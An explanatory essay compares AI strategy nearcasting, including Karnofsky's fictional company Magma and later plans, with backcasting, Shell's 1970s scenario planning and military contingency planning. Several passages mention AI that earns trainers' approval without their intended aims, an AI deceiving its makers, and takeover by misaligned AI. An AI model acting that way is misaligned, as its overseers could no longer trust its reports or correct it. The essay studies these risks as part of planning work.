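# AI nearcasting compared with backcasting, scenario planning and military contingency planning

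## What is AI nearcasting, and how does it differ from the older planning methods?

AI nearcasting is a way of planning for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The planner supposes that such AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, then works out what people in that world should do. Holden Karnofsky introduced the method and its name in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022). He was then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation he had helped to found.

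Several methods of planning for an uncertain future are older than nearcasting. Energy and sustainability researchers used backcasting, which means working backwards from a future they wanted. The oil company Shell wrote sets of scenarios and tested its decisions against them. Armed forces drew up plans for wars they might have to fight. These methods have been used for decades and have sometimes failed, while nearcasting has been used for only about four years.

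### The planning problem

The term "transformative AI" is also Karnofsky's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), traces it to an essay he wrote in 2016. The review adds that modellers often define the term by a measurable effect, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The term is defined by effects on society and leaves open what kind of machine produces them.

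Open Philanthropy had money to spend on making such AI go well, but it was hard to know what to fund because many actions that would help under one theory of the future would do harm under another. Karnofsky contrasted a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame. People in the caution frame mainly fear that developers will race each other into building AI they cannot control, so they want developers to slow down. People in the competition frame fear that the wrong government or company will get there first, so they want the right one to hurry. A grant that helps a careful company move faster looks good in the competition frame but possibly disastrous in the caution frame. To choose between the frames, a funder needs to know how serious a threat misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) poses, which is hard to judge when the AI's design is unknown and it may be decades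 away.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary too much to give planners a firm date. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 estimate.

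Karnofsky proposed that a nearcast assume the key events, above all the development of transformative AI, happen in a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". One version of this assumption, though he says not the only one, is that the AI comes soon and from methods like those the leading companies already use. He took the name from nowcasting. The election site FiveThirtyEight, for example, published a "Now-Cast" of who would win if the vote were held that day, which is easier to estimate than who will win in November. Karnofsky considered it a bit much to imagine transformative AI arriving today, but worthwhile to think through its arrival in a world close to today's.

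### What the method is supposed to deliver

He claimed three benefits for nearcasting and called all of them speculative. The first is that it gives planners a starting point. Once they have worked out the best actions for a familiar world, they can ask how specifically the real future will differ and whether those differences change the advice. This is easier than reasoning about an unfamiliar world from scratch.

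The second benefit is that a nearcast's assumptions are more likely to hold if transformative AI comes soon, when thinking done in advance is also worth more because people will have little time to react. An early arrival would probably also surprise most of the world, making work by the few who were paying attention more valuable. A reader replying to the forum post *Broad timelines* uses the same reasoning to argue that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because it is easier to aim work at a world in which less has changed.

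This argument is about where effort does the most good, and it can hold even if the near world is the less likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives soon, in a familiar world, and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives later, in a changed one. If a month of work does five times as much good in the first case, preparing for that case has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the second. The result depends on the factor of five, which nobody has measured.

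The third benefit is a feedback loop. If people nearcast now and again in a few years, they can see how the recommended actions change as the world does. Karnofsky suspected that people would learn more from repeatedly asking "what if it is just around the corner?" than from one long effort to refine a plan for a date thirty years off. He did not consider this a good feedback loop, but thought any loop was hard to find in this subject. The feedback is weaker than in election forecasting, where forecasts can be compared with results, because nearcasters can only compare one set of conclusions with another until transformative AI arrives.

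Karnofsky's main reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of the knowledge that impresses us came from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight. He replied that the evidence against futurism is thinner than its critics suppose, since earlier futurists seldom attached probabilities to their predictions, and that the track record of a style of thinking rarely proves much either way. That last point would defend almost any method, so it gives little support to nearcasting in particular. He is more persuasive when he distinguishes robust themes from details. For example, one can predict that the average global temperature will rise over the coming decades without being able to say whether it will rain on a given day next month. A usable nearcast has to rest on robust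 themes. Karnofsky had some hunches about how to identify them, such as trusting predictions about what technology will be able to do more than predictions about which products people will buy, but he admitted that he had no well-grounded test.

### Magma

To illustrate nearcasting, Karnofsky borrowed a fictional AI company called Magma from an earlier analysis by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague. Magma's leaders have good reason to think that within about a year they can build something close to what Karnofsky calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement".

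Developers reach it by training a system with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Roughly, people give the system a thumbs up when they approve of what it did and a thumbs down when they do not, until it becomes very good at earning approval. Companies trained language models in a similar way in 2022. The danger of this method is that a system can earn approval without having the aims its trainers wanted.

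The scenario assumes that Magma can delay deploying a given system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor releasing something similar and less safe in the meantime. Either Magma is well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or its closest rivals are about as careful as it is. Without this assumption, any delay would leave the decision to someone else, and most of the advice one might give Magma would be pointless.

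Little else has changed. New designs may have replaced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but AI systems still learn by trial and error, and their makers still know little about what happens inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect, but it has not fully automated science, pushed economic growth above 30 per cent a year (roughly ten times the present rate), or given anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Karnofsky planned to ask next what Magma could do to make its system safe, then what it should use a safe system for and when to deploy it, and then how the answers change without the nearcast assumption.

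He pointed out a tension in this set-up. If the world still looks much like ours and transformative AI is a year away, the change from one to the other must be extremely fast. He expected a faster transition than most people imagine, but not quite as fast as the Magma story implies, and he named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ from the story. He kept the story anyway because a single large decision about one very powerful system is easier to think about than one of many decisions that year about whether to release a slightly stronger system. He also thought that if transformative AI arrived early, it would tend to arrive abruptly anyway.

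So the assumption of a familiar world is also an assumption about speed. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* shows why that assumption matters. On one path, which the research organisation calls the silent intelligence explosion, AI improves itself inside the laboratories, and general AI arrives while the main decision-making institutions are much as they are now. Preparing to automate safety research then seems especially important. On another path, AI first greatly speeds up economic growth, and by the time anyone can build general AI, AI is already a far bigger political issue than it is today. A nearcast fits the first path well. On the second, Magma's leaders would also have to deal with the public and the government, which the story leaves out.

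### Nearcasts since 2022

Later writers have used the same device, mostly without calling it nearcasting. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagines an AI company that says it fully expects to build general AI by 2027, will carry out whatever plan he gives it, and refuses to delay by more than three months. He finds Karnofsky's 2022 list of measures insufficient for the stakes, but grants that nobody meant it as a full plan. His own plan assumes that existing safety tools will improve, but that there will be no breakthrough in safety research, major treaty, or major change in how companies build AI. He argues that, at a minimum, the company must keep its models from being stolen and make sure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not successfully deceiving its makers.

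Karnofsky assumes a world like today's because it is easier to picture. Hobbhahn does so out of prudence, since a plan that works without new help will also work with it. But this caution can narrow a plan. One reader replied that Hobbhahn had really planned for the case in which governments stay out, and that a plan built around government action would look very different.

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) start from a similar premise. They assume that present methods of building AI will continue and find it plausible that very capable systems will exist by 2030. They therefore favour measures that a developer could add to its current training process at short notice. They differ from the Magma story on speed, expecting no large jump in capability without a matching increase in computing power and research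 effort. But they set no limit on how fast those inputs might grow once AI does the research. Progress could then be gradual per unit of effort but still very fast in calendar time, which makes Karnofsky's fast transition seem somewhat less strange.

The recent scenario most similar to Magma's is "Plan C", which *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises. In it, a responsible company is in the lead, but competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The planners recommend Plan C as a way to use limited resources, but they expect something less reasonable to happen in practice. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows the plan.

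The time assumed to be available for caution was 6 to 24 months in 2022, at most 3 months in 2025, and 1 to 12 months in 2026. These figures were chosen as premises, and they measure different things: Hobbhahn's is the longest delay a company will accept, while Plan C's is a lead over rivals. The change between them is therefore not good evidence of the feedback loop. The original problem, at least, has eased. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen, many of them concrete and ready to start.

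### Nearcasting beside the older methods

A reader of the 2022 post objected to the name "nearcasting" because it resembles "nowcasting". Nowcasting earned its reputation in elections and meteorology, where forecasters have a record of success and find out quickly when they are wrong. Nearcasting has neither advantage, so the similar name makes it seem more credible than it has shown itself to be. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, but admitted that it was not perfect.

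The complaint about borrowed credit is fair, but the new name has its own problem, because scenario planners are largely interested in radical transformations, while nearcasters deliberately stretch the imagination as little as possible. O'Reilly's *What if AI in 2026 and beyond* describes the purpose of scenario planning as imagining radically different futures and then finding strategies that work in all of them.

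A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, such as the survey's even odds by 2047. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, which planners use to test decisions, not to predict. A backcast starts with a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there from the present. A contingency plan is a plan for a specified event that may never happen.

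Some documents combine these methods. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Like a backcast, it describes a desired future, and AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

| | Nearcasting | Backcasting | Scenario planning | Military contingency planning |
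|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Today's world, with transformative AI close | A desired future | A decision and the main uncertainties around it | A specified event, such as an attack on an ally |
| Number of futures | One at a time, revised as the world changes | Usually one, sometimes a few | Several, side by side | One per plan, often with branches |
| Wanted or merely possible | Possible, and often feared | Wanted | Possible | Possible and unwanted |
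| Opponent modelled? | Thinly, as competitors who limit delay | Rarely | Sometimes, as one actor among many | Yes, usually a named adversary who reacts |
| Who carries it out | An AI company or government, if it chooses to | Often many bodies with no common head | The organisation that commissioned the work | Forces under a single command |
| What is produced | Recommended actions and research priorities | A path of steps or policies | Written scenarios and decisions tested against them | A plan assigning forces, tasks and timing |

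By this comparison, nearcasting is closer to contingency planning than to the scenario planning its critic had in mind. In both nearcasting and contingency planning, planners take the present largely as given, add one event and work out what to do about it. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the same way. Defence planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one without waiting to agree.

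A nearcaster who works with one future can't compare recommendations across several, as scenario planners do. That comparison shows which recommendations hold in every future and which depend on a single load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. Karnofsky meant to loosen his assumptions one by one afterwards, but it is easy to get used to a single future. That future may be no more than the "official future", the one that people in an organisation take for granted without saying so.

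The Magma story is least developed in its treatment of competitors, who appear only as a number, the 6 to 24 months that Magma can wait. A military staff would have someone play the competitor, who might learn that Magma was holding back and speed up, which would change the number. Planners need to estimate this number carefully. In 2024 exercises described in a later RAND report by Joel Predd, Matt Chessen and Gregory Smith, the policies that participants recommended varied dramatically with how much lead time they believed they had.

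## How did Shell's scenario planning work, and did it prepare the company for the 1973 oil crisis?

The most famous success of scenario planning is at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In October 1973, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on Western governments that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War. In a brochure marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says that crude oil rose from about $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks. The company claims that its managers were mentally ready because they had already imagined such a crisis.

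Much of the story comes from Pierre Wack, a French economist who from 1971 to 1981 directed the part of Shell's planning department that studied the business environment. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, explained how his team worked and why its early efforts failed. His account is the fullest description of the method, but it needs checking against others because he was describing his own work, after the event, to an audience of managers.

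### From one forecast to four scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a planning system for every stage from the oil well to the petrol station. Its plans covered six years, the first in detail and the rest in outline. Wack thought its designers had unconsciously built it for a world of "more of the same", which was Shell's official future.

Six years was too short a planning period for Shell, which needed about five years to bring a new facility into service and about 15 to pay it off. Also in 1965, Shell asked Ted Newland, a company veteran, to start long-term studies. He told Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, that the company asked him to think about the future without explaining what it wanted from him. Early studies of the year 2000 suggested that the oil industry could not go on expanding as it had. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest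 companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead, and they came to much the same conclusion. They expected spare capacity to run out soon, the world to depend on the Middle East for any extra oil, and the producers there to keep output below the level the forecasts required. Sellers would then have more bargaining power than buyers.

Wack worked for Shell's French subsidiary at the time. He had been experimenting with scenarios, a technique he knew from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had begun selling his methods to corporations. Wack combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four possible futures. He was disappointed because the exercise produced obvious and conflicting strategies and did not help managers choose among them.

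The planners at headquarters had the same trouble with their four scenarios in 1971. Scenario I was free of surprises and came almost entirely from the old planning system. In Scenario II, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, and economic growth suffered. Growth in Scenario III was half that in Scenario I. In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear energy took market share from oil. Each scenario was internally consistent, and together they covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use them.

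Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what they would find, so Wack did not think they were afraid of uncertainty. But in exploration they could judge the odds using geological theory and comparisons with similar rock structures, whereas the scenarios gave them only the raw uncertainty. He came to see such "first-generation" scenarios as a way for planners to learn how the oil system worked, so that they could write better scenarios.

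### Predetermined elements

The planners tried to separate what was settled from what was still open, so that managers had something to reason with. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen can expect a flood at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

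The planners also studied the interests of the governments that owned the oil. For each country, they compared the size of its reserves with its "absorptive capacity", or how much oil income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had ample reserves but could not spend all the income from full production. By the oil companies' logic, Saudi Arabia would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government would then be turning oil into bank deposits that inflation would erode. Indonesia, Algeria and Venezuela could have spent far more but had limited reserves. Iran had a great deal of oil and could use the income, but the planners calculated that after about five years it would be pumping oil faster than the industry found it. It would then gain more by raising prices than by expanding output.

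He concluded that no country had both the oil to satisfy rising demand and a good reason to pump it. The yearly increase in the importing countries' needs had already grown from about one million barrels a day to two million. The planners expected much larger increases in the mid-1970s, because American natural gas production had levelled off and Japan's demand for oil was growing by some 20 per cent a year.

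The comparison with the Ganges is useful but overstates how certain the conclusion was, because the Saudi government, unlike water running downhill, could have chosen to pump more than its finances required, perhaps in return for military protection. The planners had found a strong incentive and treated it almost as a physical fact. Wack warned that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning, and a government's intentions are much harder to observe than rainfall.

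### The 1972 scenarios and the three miracles

After the failure of 1971, the planners also tried to become more persuasive. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that Wack and Newland, on retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, decided to frustrate Shell's senior executives for four or five days, until tension reached a breaking point and the executives became receptive. In September 1972 Wack presented six new scenarios to top management in what Shell's brochure calls an "enthralling three-hour performance". He drew them as a river that forked into two streams, each splitting into three.

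In the first stream, the A family, oil supplies ran short in 1975, when the oil companies and the exporting countries were due to renegotiate the Teheran agreement on producers' taxes. In one of the three A scenarios, private enterprise dealt with the shortage, and in another, governments took charge. In the third, nobody found a solution, and an energy crisis followed.

Wack thought an A scenario was most likely, but it contradicted what most people at Shell believed. He therefore used the B family to show what would have to happen to avoid the disruption. In B1, ten years of low economic growth held demand down to the available supply. But a boom was already beginning by 1972, and Wack thought no industrial country would accept the unemployment that such slow growth would bring. In B2, producers and consumers all showed great foresight, and the world got by. He admitted he could not rationally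 justify B2, but kept it because the worst does not always happen.

B3 was the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was geological. Every oil province would have to yield the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985, and Shell's exploration staff gave each a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If there were only three provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Daily output would have to reach 24 million barrels in Saudi Arabia, 13 million in Africa, and 6 million in Alaska and Canada. The second miracle was political, since every major producer would have to run down its reserves to suit its customers, even if it had no use for the money. The third was that there would be no war in the region, accident, or unexpected jump in demand, because no spare capacity would be left to cover one.

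B3 was in effect a list of the assumptions that Shell's investment plans depended on. Managers who wanted to keep building refineries and ordering tankers could see from it what they were counting on. This was probably more persuasive than another argument that a crisis was likely, because it put the burden of proof on the people who expected business as usual.

It did get the attention of top management, who extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. Wack thought he had also won over many of the managers below the top level. But within months he found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios and preparing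 for an A outcome. He did not explain how he arrived at that fraction, though he had little reason to invent one that reflected badly on his own work. He decided that managers would not behave differently until they changed their "microcosm", his word for a decision maker's mental picture of the world.

### The rapids and the phantoms

In Wack's account, the planners then redesigned the scenarios around what managers worried about. By 1973 they regarded the disruption as predetermined, though they did not know when it would come or how high the price would go. They dropped the B family and wrote the disruption into their surprise-free scenario. Like a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, Shell would leave a calm stretch of river, pass through "the rapids" and have to live in a new habitat.

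For managers in exploration and production, this meant they were about to lose most of their concessions. Managers in refining and marketing learned that their industry, which had always grown faster than the economy, would now grow more slowly. The planners also simulated an oil shock before, during and after an ordinary economic downturn, so that managers would prepare for it in each phase of the business cycle.

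Many executives were still reluctant to stop building because the economy was growing faster than at any time since the Korean War. For them, the planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late. These delays matched the time Shell typically needed to bring a new facility into service and to pay it off. The planners considered both scenarios illusions, but used them to measure regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved.

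Wack gave no regret figures, but an invented example shows how the test works. Suppose a refinery ordered in 1973 loses $80 million if the disruption comes promptly, loses $50 million if it comes 5 years late, when the refinery has just opened, and earns $60 million if it comes 15 years late. Not ordering the refinery earns $0 in all three cases.

| | Disruption on time | 5 years late | 15 years late |
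|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if Shell orders the refinery | $80 million | $50 million | 0 |
| Regret if Shell does not order it | 0 | 0 | $60 million |

With these numbers, ordering the refinery pays on average only if the 15-year delay has roughly an even chance or better. A manager who doubts the planners' timing can therefore still agree with their advice. Someone nearcasting transformative AI could likewise ask what today's preparations would cost if the AI arrived 15 years later than assumed.

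Wack thought that the 1973 scenarios succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. But he also wrote that if any managers were not yet fully convinced, the events of October "soon made them believers", and that the planners could appreciate the power of scenarios only when the embargo began. It is hard to tell from his account how many managers the planners had convinced beforehand.

### How much did the planners foresee?

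Shell's planners warned of trouble in the oil market before the embargo. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) quotes Shell's internal scenario books. In the January 1973 book, the planners expected a break in the price and availability of oil before 1980 in all three A scenarios. Wack had expected the break to come in 1975, about two years too late, and had linked it to a tax negotiation rather than a war. He could fairly reply that the embargo did so much damage because the market was already as tight as he had predicted.

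The planners did less well on price. In a January 1971 report, according to Jefferson, they apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. Two years later their most extreme scenario, "Energy Crisis", went no higher than $6.15. The price then rose to about $11. *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's 2003 profile of Wack in strategy+business, gives a more flattering account, in which the planners told Shell's managers in 1972 and early 1973 that oil could reach $10.

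Some people around Shell probably discussed higher prices than the planners published. Turnbull found that Sir David Barran, a Shell chairman, had warned the British prime minister in October 1971 of prices similar to those in a later government study, which ranged from $3.75 to $9. Jefferson says he had given Barran a guess of $10 to $12. But Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist only in January 1974, after the embargo had begun. He also had his own forecasts to defend and thinks Wack got too much credit. His quotations from the scenario books are therefore better evidence than his memory of what he told Barran.

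There is also some doubt about when the 1973 scenarios were written. Jefferson traces "the Rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, and credits the term to a colleague, Gareth Price. Wilkinson and Kupers count six scenarios issued in January 1973 and two more, on the likelihood of an energy shortage, issued nine months later, about when the crisis began. Turnbull could not find the original report for the 1973 planning cycle in Wack's archive and relied on a summary in the October 1974 book. One paper, from May 1973, clearly predates the embargo. In it the planners described a single scenario that threatened the "well-being and progress of the industrialised world", though they conceded that it rested on an extreme assumption. Wack's retrospective account, in which a failure in 1972 taught the planners how to succeed in 1973, may be neater than what happened.

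### Did Shell act on the scenarios?

Bretton Fosbrook, a historian of science and technology, offers another explanation for the method's reputation in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017). Fosbrook argues that scenarios gained legitimacy through the "thought leadership" industry of the late twentieth century, as companies came to rely on the personal authority of charismatic practitioners. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook also questions whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations, and thinks that Wack and his admirers built up his reputation afterwards.

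Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but replies that Wack's papers show the planners did influence the company. Shell's leaders decided to warn governments because of the crisis scenario. Shell had also begun to diversify in 1967, when Newland first warned of trouble, and later invested in uranium enrichment, South African coal and a mining group. Turnbull adds that Shell's spending on geophysics helped it discover the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971.

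This is good evidence that Shell listened to its long-range planners. It is weaker evidence for Wack's scenarios, because the diversification began four years before he joined the team in London, and Shell had found the Brent field before he presented the A and B families of scenarios. The warnings to governments do follow from the scenarios, but they are a different kind of result from the diversification. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) sees the scenarios as Shell's attempt to persuade its own managers and Western governments that multinational oil companies still had a lasting role. A company can succeed at that without changing its refineries.

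Not all the investments that followed from the planners' work were good. In January 1971 they suggested that higher oil prices would bring on more coal and nuclear energy. Jefferson says this led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled nuclear reactor, at great cost in 1973. Shell concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. If so, the planners did influence Shell's decisions, though Shell lost money in this case.

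Kleiner complains that Shell often seemed to ignore its own scenarios, and that heeding them might have saved it from some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s. This is compatible with Jefferson's account, because Shell was a loose federation of hundreds of companies whose managers could draw different lessons from the same scenarios, or none. But anyone who credits the scenarios with Shell's successes also has to count failures such as the reactor.

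The main evidence that scenario planning greatly benefited Shell is how well the company did afterwards. In its brochure, Shell claims gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them, but it does not name any of them. In strategy+business, Kleiner writes that Shell introduced everyday economies before the crisis, and that it rose from being the industry's "Ugly Sister" to one of its two leaders, alongside Exxon. However, Andersson notes that oil companies in general made spectacular profits from the price rise. Exxon's success does not show whether scenario planning helped, because Exxon had also been a client of Kahn's institute.

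Other oil companies also saw trouble coming. According to Andersson, a 1967 BP study foresaw that OPEC, the exporters' organisation, might restrict supply, and Turnbull found that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. They found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, and they described the story about the 1970s oil crises as "mythology". Their conclusion is more convincing because both admired the method and had worked at Shell, one as a scenario planner and the other as an executive.

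The most specific examples of scenarios changing decisions date from after 1973. Jefferson recalls persuading Shell's chemicals planners in the mid-1970s that an apparent recovery in demand was only customers rebuilding their stocks. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to discourage the expansion of Shell's European refineries. In his experience, the scenario team mainly curbed unfounded enthusiasm for heavy investment. He criticizes its leaders, Wack and Newland, for paying too little attention to the risk of upheaval in the Middle East before the second oil shock of 1979, and for preparing too late for the later fall in prices. Jefferson himself had predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran, by his own account on a hunch, but found only one supporter on the team. Kleiner, however, writes that Shell's planners gave warning of both the 1979 shock and the fall in prices.

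### Prepared, but for what?

Shell's directors were probably better prepared to recognise the crisis than to withstand it. Wilkinson and Kupers report that the committee of managing directors had already considered a comparable scenario when the embargo began. The directors could therefore start deciding what to do without first having to accept that such a crisis was possible. One of the planners replied, "We're not forecasters. We're your 'personal trainers,'" when colleagues congratulated them on their forecast.

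Wack and Jefferson disagree about how well Shell was prepared for the economic consequences. Wack wrote that the three simulations led Shell to prepare for a much worse downturn than it otherwise would have. Jefferson arrived a few months into the crisis and found the growth and inflation estimates circulating at the time too optimistic. He says that the shock affected both more than Shell's operating companies had anticipated. His colleagues on the scenario team had also expected the oil exporters to have serious trouble recycling their surplus money into the world economy, but the exporters did not.

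Wack presented the six scenarios only 13 months before the embargo, and a new oil facility took about five years to bring into service. Shell therefore had too little time to rebuild its business, but it could have stopped ordering refineries and tankers. Neither Wack nor his critics provide a dated list of the orders that Shell, Exxon and BP cancelled or postponed before October 1973, which would show whether Shell cut back sooner than its rivals.

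## When does starting from the present mislead a plan?

Many of Shell's managers kept building refineries and tankers in the early 1970s because they assumed the oil market would keep growing. Peter Schwartz, who later worked in planning at Shell, called such a belief an organisation's "official future". He co-founded Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that taught scenario planning to companies, public bodies and charities from the late 1980s.

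*Planning for Multiple Futures*, O'Keefe's (2000) review of Schwartz's book on scenarios, describes the official future as the one an organisation thinks most likely or most wants. *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), GBN's guide for non-profit organisations, defines it more broadly as a set of shared beliefs about the outside world, good and bad, that an organisation's members implicitly expect to come true. The broader definition is more useful because people can take bad news for granted too. Campaigners who are sure that no government will listen to them also have an official future, and it limits what they try. O'Keefe warns that people who plan for a single future don't test their decisions against any other or look for signs that another is on its way.

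### How consultants find it, and why it lasts

Since nobody has written the official future down, GBN's consultants start by interviewing people inside the organisation, especially those who make the decisions. They ask what is settled and what is uncertain about a period such as the next ten years. They may ask someone to look back from the end of that period and describe how the organisation succeeded, and then how it failed. Van der Heijden reports in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process* that interviewers often open by asking which three questions the person would put to an oracle. The interviewer then lets the person lead the conversation, to find out what puzzles or worries them.

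Consultants also read the organisation's current strategy and work out what its writers must have believed. This can be better evidence than the interviews, because people may call a market uncertain even though they have committed all their money to one outcome. The consultants then summarise the shared assumptions, show the draft to the people they interviewed, and ask outside experts what they would dispute. The decision makers then compare the summary with their strategy and with current events. Scearce and Fulton suggest that planners can build scenarios by asking how the official future could be wrong and writing at least two stories that depart from it.

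Success helps an official future to last, because a profitable company can go for years without noticing that an assumption is wrong. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, by Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, reviews several studies of managers who held on to an outdated picture of their business. In one, managers of Scottish knitwear firms were asked to name their serious competitors and named almost only other Scottish firms, though Scottish firms made less than 5 per cent of the world's knitwear. Another study compared 25 years of letters to shareholders from two railway companies. The company that survived had adapted its strategy as conditions changed, while the other made no fundamental change until it was nearly bankrupt, though a comparison of two companies can't prove much.

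Fear can also keep people acting on an official future. Wright and colleagues draw on a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, in which people who see a serious threat but no better option tend to put the decision off, pass it to someone else, or exaggerate the advantages of what they are already doing. An earlier study by Hodgkinson and Wright found all three responses among nine senior managers at a company they called Beta Co, whose main product was under threat from new technology. The managers went on acting on an official future that some of them no longer believed. One thought the company would be gone in ten years if it did not change, but said the decision belonged to the board. Another saw "no real rush to adapt".

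### Why Wack kept a surprise-free scenario

The scenario exercise at Beta Co failed. Wright and colleagues argue that scenarios can reinforce inertia if they show managers that their strategy will fail but offer no acceptable alternative. Wack had met a similar problem at Shell. In his experience, a "surprise-free" scenario, in which the future unfolds as most managers expect, rarely came true. He still considered it essential because managers could recognise their own outlook in it. If every scenario seemed alien, they would probably find the exercise threatening and dismiss it.

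A surprise-free scenario is therefore a written version of the official future, presented alongside other scenarios for comparison. The danger is that managers will treat the familiar scenario as the forecast and ignore the rest. Wack addressed this with his three-miracles scenario, which showed how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual.

### Forecasts at turning points

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow's world will be much like today's, so their forecasts work until a major shift, which is when managers most need them.

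His best evidence comes from Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who examined the record of the best-known forecasters of the American economy since 1970. They were quite successful for more than half of the period, but made large errors on four occasions. In 1973 and early 1974 they did not foresee a severe recession, and later mistook it for an "energy spasm". From mid-1977 to early 1978 they missed the coming rise in inflation. During the 1980 recession they underestimated the recovery, and in 1981 and early 1982 they underestimated both the next recession and the fall in inflation that came with it. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was 2.1 per cent growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

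The forecasters were too pessimistic in 1980 and too optimistic in 1981, which suggests that they expected existing conditions, good or bad, to last.

In early 1971 the *Harvard Business Review* published the views of American executives who made the same mistake about the whole of the 1970s. They expected inflation to average nearly 4.5 per cent a year, no worse than it already was, and unemployment to stay close to 5.5 per cent. They thought recessions would remain mild because government spending and the growth of services had made the economy more "recession-proof". Inflation actually averaged about 7 per cent over the decade. The executives had been slightly more pessimistic about inflation than economists were at the time.

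Forecasters who had lived through one turning point still missed the next. Wack also prints a forecast of world oil demand that a major oil company made in 1978, five years after the embargo. The company spent more than most on studying the future and gave a range instead of a single figure, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside that range.

Wack's cases show that expertise, money and a margin of error offer little protection when the change is large. They do not show how often a planner who starts from the present will be wrong, because Wack chose them to make a point and extrapolation fails at turning points almost by definition.

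In a more recent case, researchers expected too little change in AI, even though it was already improving quickly. According to the forum post *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously*, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until 2027, but it could do so by 2023. The post attributes this error to the researchers' habit of judging the future by the limitations they work with every day. This is only one milestone, and people can disagree about what counts as simple code, but the explanation is plausible and would apply equally well to the knitwear managers.

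### Is nearcasting's assumption an official future?

Karnofsky openly assumes a world otherwise like today's and does not expect the assumption to hold exactly, so as he presents it, it is not an official future. He also includes the greatest disruption, transformative AI, in his story, whereas the executives of 1971 left theirs out. Because a nearcaster already assumes that transformative AI will arrive, only the other changes by then can come as a surprise.

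The assumption also covers only the period before the AI arrives, and planners who extend it further make a different mistake. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post addressed to animal advocates, criticises those who plan for a future in which transformative AI exists but factory farming continues much as before. It argues that an AI able to replace human labour and judgement everywhere would change technology and society too radically for farming to continue in that way. Factory farming may or may not survive, but nobody can infer its survival from the state of the world when the AI arrives.

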